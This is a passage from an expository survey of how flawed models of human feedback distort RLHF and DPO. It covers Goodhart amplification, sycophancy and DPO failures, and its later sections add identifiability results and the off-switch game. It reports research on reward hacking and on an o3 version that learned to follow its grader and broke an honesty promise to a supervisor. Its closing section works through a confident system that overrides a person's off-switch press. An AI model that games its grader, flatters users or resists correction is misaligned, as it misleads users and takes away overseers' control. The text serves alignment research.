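Another bound holds however wrong the reward model is. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy has a KL divergence of D from the reference policy, Pinsker's inequality implies that its average true reward is at most √(D/2) below the reference policy's. The drop is at most 0.1 when D = 0.02, but when D = 2 the bound is 1, which is the whole range of rewards.

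Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models what happens between these extremes. The learned reward is a mixture of true quality q and a spurious feature s, such as a confident tone:

r̂ = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Training then multiplies each response's original probability by exp(αq/λ) · exp((1 − α)s/λ), up to a constant. The second factor favours the spurious feature more strongly as λ shrinks. Gans calls this Goodhart amplification, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

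In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and there are three responses:

| Response | Share under reference policy | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model looks good. Over the reference policy's responses, its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly. But the worst response has the highest learned reward. Gans points out that average quality falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as λ goes to zero. The closed form for the trained policy shows that it rises first:

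| λ | Share of response 3 | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Early on, training mostly replaces response 2 with response 1, which improves the policy. Once response 2 is nearly gone, training can raise the learned reward further only by giving response 3 more often. The learned reward keeps rising the whole time, so a developer who watches only that number would not notice the policy getting worse.

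### Why the scale of the reward matters

The trained policy depends only on the ratio r̂/λ, so tripling every learned reward has the same effect as cutting λ to a third. In Gans's example, a developer who sets λ to 0.03 gets a quality of 0.861. Tripling the rewards lowers the quality to 0.784, the same as setting λ to 0.01 with the original rewards.

A Bradley-Terry fit with the wrong sharpness makes this kind of error. If it assumes a sharpness of b = 1, the effective penalty weight is λ divided by the raters' actual sharpness. Careful raters therefore push the policy further from the reference than careless raters with the same preferences. Correlated noise has a similar effect. The factor of 1.17 that Bakshi and colleagues found for summaries from the same policy would act like a 15% cut in λ.

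Some developers adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which cancels an error in the overall scale but not errors that differ between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, one better than the other by 1, but raters judge the first prompt with a sharpness of 2 and the second with 0.5. If the two responses to each prompt start out equally likely and λ is 1, the trained policy gives the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. The policy changes most where raters are most consistent, which may not be where quality matters most.

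### When the penalty fails completely

These bounds require rewards to stay within fixed limits. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards without such limits. They write the learned reward as true utility plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies provably have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, but very occasionally gives a response whose learned reward has an enormous error.

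For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 15 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail is exponential instead, so that the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same two changes each add about 10, and each has a divergence of about 10.

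If true utility has a light tail, a policy whose divergence from the reference policy is near zero has almost the same average utility as the reference policy, so all of the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and they think it more likely that the divergence also grows during ordinary training.

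The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues conclude that average utility then rises without limit as λ shrinks, if utility has no upper limit. The last step of their proof assumes its conclusion, but a shorter argument works if the tails are light enough for the trained policy to exist at every λ. The training factor exp((utility + error)/λ) is the product of one factor for utility and one for the error. Because utility and error are independent, training changes the distribution of utility exactly as it would if there were no error.

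Independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In one of the paper's examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores come almost entirely from responses in that range. The paper states that the average utility of high-scoring responses goes to 0, but the limit should be 1, because responses at the top of the range need a smaller error to reach a high score. With either limit, average utility stops improving as scores rise, whereas without the error it would rise forever.

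Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so a policy would gain little by exploiting it. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

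These tests do not explain why an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that optimising a learned reward too far lowers true utility. Independent, light-tailed errors should prevent this. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent, as in Gans's example, where the most overrated response is also the worst. Capping the rewards would rule out catastrophic Goodhart but would not fix that example, because no reward in it exceeds 1 already.

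### DPO can make a policy worse with perfect data

DPO has no separate reward model, so any limit on the policy also limits the rewards DPO can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can harm the policy even if raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the data is unlimited.

Each policy π has an implicit reward, λ · log(π/π₀). Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward is closest to the true reward, measured by the same weighted KL divergence that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit minimises. If some policy's implicit reward matches the true reward up to a constant, DPO finds that policy. Otherwise, the policy it chooses depends on how often raters compared each pair.

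In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each response a third of the time. Nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses.

1. Raters correctly prefer the first response to the third, by a reward gap of 1.
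2. The implicit rewards are λθ, −λθ and 0, up to a constant. To match the gap of 1, DPO sets λθ = 1.
3. A positive θ makes the first response more likely, but it also makes the second less likely, because one parameter controls both.
4. At λ = 2, θ is 0.5. The best response falls from 33% to 19%, the second-best rises from 33% to 51%, and the mean reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88.

No rater made a systematic mistake here, and DPO minimised its loss exactly. The failure comes from a policy that cannot express the true rewards, combined with an uneven choice of pairs. With λ still at 2, and the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs, the result changes as follows:

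| Comparisons of the first and third responses | θ | Probability of the best response | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 |
| 65% | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 24% | 1.92 |
| Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 19% | 1.88 |

Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and colleagues, which argued that DPO needs a reference policy that covers every response. Here the reference policy covers all three responses equally, so such coverage is not enough.

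The example only works if some pairs of responses are compared more often than others. If developers drew both responses in each comparison from the reference policy, as the paper's setup describes, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. Real datasets often mix responses from several models, so uneven comparisons are plausible. A language model also has billions of parameters instead of one, and the example does not show how often such a conflict arises in practice.

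### What two-stage RLHF does differently

Two-stage RLHF cannot lower the mean reward in this way if the first stage learns the true reward exactly and the second stage finds the best policy in its class. The reference policy is in the class and has a KL penalty of zero, so the chosen policy's mean reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's mean reward. The penalty is never negative, so the chosen policy's mean reward must also be at least that high. In the example, with λ = 2, two-stage RLHF sets θ to about −0.33. The best response then has a probability of 45%, and the mean reward is 2.13.

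The guarantee disappears if the reward model is wrong, as Gans's example shows. The advantage of two-stage training over DPO is that a separate reward model can represent rewards that the policy cannot. The second stage then optimizes for the best compromise over the policy's own responses instead of over the pairs in the dataset.

Gopalan and colleagues use this difference to repair DPO. Their analysis assumes that λ is large, so the policy stays close to the reference. Many reward functions then lead two-stage RLHF to the same policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the first two responses doesn't change that policy, because the gain from giving the first more often exactly offsets the loss from giving the second less often.

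Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty term pushes these numbers towards combinations that would not change the RLHF policy. The true rewards in the example are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can represent them as an implicit reward of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus an adjustment of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This gives λθ = −0.5 regardless of which pairs are common. At λ = 2, θ is −0.25 and the mean reward is 2.09, slightly below the exact RLHF result because the analysis is approximate.

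On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, AuxDPO improved Llama 3.1 8B more than DPO did:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on part of MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often three models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, though IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in at least one. These results are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that the paper's explanation of why DPO fails is correct. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by absorbing noisy labels, and the MMLU-Pro test measures correct answers, not how well a policy satisfies raters.

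### How RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. For a prompt containing a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. The trained policy then satisfies

odds of agreeing after training = odds before · (m₁/m₀)

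Here m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. Training amplifies sycophancy exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response has a learned reward 0.2 higher than every correction, training at λ = 0.1 raises agreement to 76%.

When λ is large, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. When λ is smaller, a few extreme rewards can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections get 0 and 1% get 3. At λ = 1, training more than doubles the odds of agreement. At λ = 0.2, it divides them by about 220, because the policy concentrates on the few excellent corrections. A few extremely persuasive flattering responses could instead raise the odds of agreement.

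Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses to the raters. They take every pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, convert the agreeing response's win rate to log-odds, and average the results, weighting each response by its probability under the reference policy. If raters follow Bradley-Terry and the reward model fits them perfectly, this average equals the reward gap. In that case, a positive average means the reward model favours agreement.

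Even under Bradley-Terry, one type of response can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 85% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 15% beat it only 5% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 52% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.10, so corrections get a higher reward on average.

When Bradley-Terry is false, even the average log-odds can be wrong about which responses get the higher fitted reward. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. The average log-odds is 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the fitted rewards of the agreeing responses are on average between 0.06 and 0.07 lower than those of the corrections. The preferences contain a cycle, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the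 time. The preference for b over d has log-odds of 3.9 and dominates the average, but no reward function can reproduce it alongside the rest of the cycle. The fitted rewards therefore understate b's advantage over d, which reverses the sign of the gap between agreement and correction.

A weaker version of the result survives misspecification. If all true and fitted win rates between agreeing and correcting responses lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

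reward gap ≥ average log-odds − (average error in win rates) / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the average log-odds must exceed 0.56 to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement. That corresponds to a win rate of 64%, so the guarantee applies only when the bias is fairly strong.

To see how common such a gap is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to questions. For each one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with open reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts.

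They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour with best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and decreased on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from. However, the researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of response, so the reward models may partly be scoring style.

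Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt. It subtracts λ · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing response whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. They do not test the correction, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

Raters may choose answers that agree with them but that they would not endorse on reflection, so this kind of sycophancy can arise without a mistake in the reward model.

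### Models that follow the grader

In all of these examples, training changes how often a policy gives particular responses. Training might also teach a model a more general strategy, which is to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They use "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model's output, not a human rater.

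Observing ordinary behaviour cannot settle the question, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
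3. They gave both copies the same task and measured the difference in behaviour.

In one task, the model could finish a coding job only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training. Results changed much less in comparisons that did not involve the grader.

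To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

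Errors in a reward are more worrying when a model has learned to follow its grader. In the closed form for RLHF, a flaw in the reward affects only the responses that the reward overrates. But such a model could exploit a different flaw in a new task, once it has information about what the grader rewards.

The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The promise experiment compares only two stages of one training run, and the fictional documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The study did not test reward models fitted to human comparisons, so it leaves open whether RLHF alone teaches the same strategy.

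## Can a learner detect or repair a wrong model of the human?

To repair its model of the human, a learner has to work out which choices reflect what people want and which are mistakes. It cannot do this from behaviour alone, because many combinations of preferences and mistakes lead to the same choices. Every repair therefore needs information or assumptions beyond the choices themselves.

### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

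Suppose a person takes cake instead of fruit at lunch every day. At least four explanations fit:

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless of reward |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the better option, except when cake is in sight |

A system meant to help this person should serve cake under the first explanation and fruit under the second and fourth. Observing more lunches won't distinguish the explanations, because all four predict cake every time.

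In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The theorem assumes the learner already knows what the person does in every situation, so observing more behaviour would not help it identify the reward function.

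The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The first three explanations in the table have general versions that add only a few lines to that description. In the general version of the first, every action the person takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0, so the person never makes a mistake.
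3. These crude explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward also adds very little to the length of the description. A learner can therefore barely use simplicity to tell a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

"Barely" here means within a constant that depends on the programming language. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a 20-bit difference means odds of about a million to one. The proof doesn't rule out a prior that strongly favours the right sign, but it gives no reason to expect one, and the data would never correct a prior that favoured the wrong sign.

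Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would endorse is much longer than the crude ones, because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate compared with wine. If they are right, a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour the crude explanations.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Preference learning avoids the problem by assuming that people pick what they want more often than what they don't. In the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing the sign of both the sharpness b and the reward gap leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A rater who picks y₁ 73% of the time might have a gap of 1 and b = 1, or a gap of −1 and b = −1. Learners rule out the second case by taking b to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, because observation cannot establish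 them.

Assuming that people choose nearly rationally is often harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The assumption does little harm there because drivers mostly choose sensible routes. It is riskier for judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how long a project will take.

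Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough by itself, because a person who maximises a reward in every task looks the same as one who minimises its negative. They therefore added one of two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. With known rewards, the method has two steps:

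1. Train a neural network to turn the known rewards into the person's observed behaviour.
2. Freeze the network, then search for the rewards that make it reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks.

In simulations, learning how the human plans could work better than assuming the wrong planner. But the learned network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of correcting the bias. Better networks might change this, but the method also assumes that people have the same biases across tasks, which may not be true.

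Another approach is to combine several kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each kind as a noisy choice from a set of options. If a person praises a robot, for example, the learner infers that the person probably prefers what the robot did to what they expected it to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this approach to six types, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. Combining types helps if their errors differ. Someone might pick a flattering answer in a comparison but never write one as a demonstration, and the conflict would show that at least one feedback model is wrong, though not which one. The learner also needs a separate feedback model for each type, and a bias that affects every type will go unnoticed.

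Developers can also use a small set of answers they trust. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a large set of comparisons labelled by an AI judge with a small set labelled by humans. The method measures how much the training loss on the small set changes when AI labels replace human ones, then subtracts this difference from the loss on the large set. On average, this cancels the judge's systematic errors, while the large set still reduces random error. The method does not need the judge to agree with people, but it treats the human labels as accurate, so any bias in them remains.

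A developer can also write a normative assumption directly into the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) models reward as a weighted sum of listed behaviours and fits the weights to the preferences of an AI judge told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fit gave it a positive weight. A second version forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviours, which blocks the bias whatever the labels are, but only for behaviours that the developer has listed and classified correctly.

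### Which errors show up in the data?

A learner can detect an error only if the error makes its predictions worse. The obvious test is to compare predicted win rates with new comparisons from the same raters:

| Error | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Preferences form a cycle, and raters compare all pairs equally often | Win rates of 70% where the model predicts 50% |
| Preferences form a cycle, but raters almost never compare one pair | Almost no misfit |
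| Assumed sharpness is wrong by the same factor everywhere | No misfit, because the rewards rescale |
| All raters slightly favour flattery | No misfit, because the model learns to reward flattery |

If a model predicts a 50% win rate for a response and the true rate is 70%, about 50 new comparisons of the same pair are usually enough to detect the error. If the true rate is 53%, it takes about 2,200. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a model that predicts 70% of choices correctly might be perfect if raters pick the better response only 70% of the time. Asking several raters about the same pair helps distinguish noise in their choices from errors in the model.

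*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calculates how a systematic shift in raters' choices changes a reward model. If the shift raises a response's win rate from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.1, that gap multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the response by 3.3, so a response that the reference policy gives half the time would appear 77% of the time. New comparisons from raters with the same bias would match the reward model's predictions, so they would not reveal the error.

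A reward model trained on meaningless labels can still produce scores that follow a pattern. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models. When half the labels were swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses controlled edits to build pairs of responses that differ in one feature suspected of causing bias, then compares the reward model's preferences with those of humans. The model's preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. This test can find errors that the model adds to human judgment, but not biases that it shares with the human majority.

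No statistical test on the same kind of data can detect those shared biases. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two worlds produce the same data but have different best actions. Any procedure then chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

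Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, construct such a pair of worlds for a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options really succeed 60% and 20% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 80% and 60%, and chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the real rates. An observer who knew the real rates could tell the biased user from an unbiased one in this example, because the biased user would take longer to abandon the worse option.

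An observer can sometimes detect confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias, who dismisses failures more readily when confident, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures identifies the biased user, but only if that user starts out very confident. For example, if the chance of noticing a failure is the square of the user's doubt, an error rate of 10% requires a user who already expects the option to succeed about 98% of the time. The test does not work for a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure. It also shows only whether the user is biased, not what they want, and the observer has to make a service fail on purpose.

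### Giving the data less weight

A learner that suspects its model is wrong can update more cautiously. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η:

posterior ∝ prior · likelihood^η

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Grünwald and van Ommen propose adjusting η for the regressions in which the standard posterior favoured bad models. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by testing how well draws from the posterior predict each data point before the learner sees it. In one run with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted much better than the standard posterior. When the model was right, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes.

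In the earlier example with 30 wins and 20 losses, η = 0.4 cuts the odds between the two false candidates from about 1,000,000:1 to 256:1. Tempering can also correct intervals that are too narrow. When 100 people each answered the same question ten times, the posterior variance was a tenth of what it should have been, and η = 0.1 would fix this exactly. A single η cannot fix every interval if people repeat their answers on some topics but not others.

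Tempering replaces the assumption that each observation deserves full weight with the assumption that one discount, η, suits all the data. It does not change which wrong model fits best. If raters favour flattery, a learner with any fixed η above zero still becomes certain that flattery is good, but more slowly.

### Bayesian reward models and pessimism

A Bayesian reward model gives each response a range of plausible scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a list of factors, with priors that push most factors towards zero, and report that this makes the reward model harder to exploit. This prior rests on the assumption that few features matter and that misleading ones are easy to discard. If length consistently predicts choices, a model with such a prior may well keep length as a factor.

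The model still ends with the Bradley-Terry formula, so its uncertainty covers which scores are right, but not whether raters' choices reflect something other than quality. Personalised reward models have the same limit, since they still need a feedback model for each person's choices.

Pessimism uses this uncertainty to avoid responses that the data covers poorly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, do this with an ensemble:

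1. Split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a DPO-style policy on each.
2. Give each response a weight based on the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale.
3. Sample responses in proportion to these weights.

For a finite list of prompts and responses, the resulting policy provably competes with any policy whose responses the data covers well, whereas ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy. Unlike some earlier pessimistic methods, this one doesn't require the developer to know how the responses in the dataset were produced. But the theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

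An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. If 10,000 comparisons are split among five models, each model's estimate of the reward gap will usually be within 0.1 of 0.41, although the true gap is 0. The models agree closely, so taking the lowest estimate hardly reduces the error.

### Worst cases over sets of models

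A learner can be pessimistic about the feedback model. Suppose a developer believes that flattery changes win rates by at most 5 percentage points. If a flattering response wins 60% of its comparisons, its win rate without the bias would be between 55% and 65%, so it is probably better. If it wins 53%, the range is 48% to 58%, and a cautious learner should not favour it. More data makes the 53% estimate more precise, but the range stays at least 10 points wide.

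Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this kind of reasoning to learning and planning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst-case distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. This weakens the realisability requirement, because the truth only has to lie inside one of the sets.

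The guarantee is weaker, because the agent is guaranteed only the worst-case value of the set that contains the truth. Someone also has to decide how large the sets should be, because the comparisons cannot supply limits such as the 5-point limit on flattery. If the sets allow for people choosing what they like less, the worst case becomes nearly useless. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward function is possible, every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Algorithms that tolerate a limited number of false answers also need that limit to come from outside the data.

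### Ranking without a choice curve

Some methods avoid the Bradley-Terry curve. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that ranks options by their Borda scores. It repeatedly compares each unplaced option with a random other one, updates its win rate, and places it once the confidence intervals are far enough apart. The guarantee holds for any fixed pairwise win rates, including cyclic ones, as long as the comparisons are independent and the relevant Borda scores differ.

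Heckel and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy, with all win rates staying away from 0% and 100%, knowing the choice curve reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The difference is much larger when choices are almost noiseless. A sorting method can then use transitivity to find the best of n options with about n · log n comparisons, while their algorithm, which assumes no choice curve, needs about n² · log n. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants, that is about 7,000 comparisons versus 7 million.

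They also simulated what happens when the assumed structure is wrong. They started with ten options whose win rates followed Bradley-Terry and replaced a growing share of those rates with random numbers. Their algorithm kept finding the option with the highest Borda score. Two methods that rely on more structure, one based on sorting and the other on a form of stochastic transitivity, needed many more comparisons and often chose the wrong option, even when the departure from Bradley-Terry was small.

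An ordinary maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs also recovers the Borda order. The Bradley-Terry methods that failed use the assumed structure to decide which comparisons to skip. The simulation defines the right answer by Borda score, so the algorithm has replaced an assumption about how people choose with one about what a good ranking is. It also cannot score options that nobody has compared, whereas a reward model has to score new responses.

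### Would it help to know where the feedback is biased?

Sometimes raters may be unreliable only on a small share of prompts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calls these prompts hard and gives them a share α of the total. Two possible worlds have opposite rewards on the hard prompts, and the raters' choices there differ from an even split by ε. After n prompts, the paper's lower bound on a learner's loss in the worse of the two worlds is

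(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), with κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε² for small ε

where γ is the average loss from using the policy that is best in the other world. The paper then introduces a calibration oracle, which flags the hard prompts. With its help, a learner can reduce the loss to η using about

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

prompts. Gaikwad concludes that the oracle removes the limit, but the proof does not show this.

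For α = 1%, ε = 0.1 and a target loss of a tenth of γ, the lower bound for a learner without the oracle is 1,130 prompts, while the method with the oracle uses about 11,500. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²) when ε is small, so the bounds do not show that a learner with the oracle needs fewer prompts than one without it.

The definition of the feedback also conflicts with the proof. According to the definition, raters pick the better response on hard prompts 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. But the better response is y₁ in the first world and y₂ in the second, so raters pick y₁ 60% of the time in both. The two worlds produce identical data, and a learner cannot tell them apart even if the hard prompts are flagged.

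Under the proof's assumptions, y₁ instead wins 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second. Raters then favour the better response in both worlds, so their answers are noisy but not biased, and enough comparisons solve the problem without an oracle.

Flags could still reduce the number of labels needed in this noisy version. A developer who sends only flagged prompts to raters needs about 115 labels, while one who doesn't know which prompts are hard and takes a simple majority over all prompts needs more than a million. Gaikwad does not prove that every method without flags needs that many.

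In the biased version, the learner needs correct answers as well as flags. The two worlds disagree on every hard prompt, so a single answer known to be correct on a hard prompt would show which world is real.

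## Do safety arguments built on a system's uncertainty survive a wrong model?

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, because their corrections are evidence of what they want. Some researchers hope to make AI safe using this incentive. Others propose a separate check that blocks an action if a plausible theory of the world predicts harm. Both ideas rely on the system's own probabilities, and a system with a wrong model can assign high probability to something false.

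### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a system that is considering a plan. The plan has utility U for a person, who knows U. The system wants to maximise the person's utility but has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth E[U], the average of U under its beliefs.
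- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the system thinks U could be either positive or negative. But the person's choice has to depend on U. If the system treats the switch as a random event unrelated to U, deferring cannot beat the better of the other two options.

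### A confident system overrides people

A system that knows people make mistakes may prefer its own judgment to theirs. Suppose it believes its plan is good (U = +1) with probability p > 1/2 and bad (U = −1) otherwise. It also believes the person misjudges the plan with probability e.

1. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.
2. If the system defers, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.
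3. Deferring is therefore better only if e is below 1 − p.

At p = 0.99, the system defers only if it thinks people err less than 1% of the time. If it thinks they err 2% of the time, acting is worth 0.98 and deferring 0.97, so it overrides them. If someone pressed the switch, it would think there was a 67% chance that the press was a mistake.

None of this depends on whether the plan is actually good. If the plan is bad and people really err 2% of the time, deferring loses 0.02 on average, while acting loses 1.

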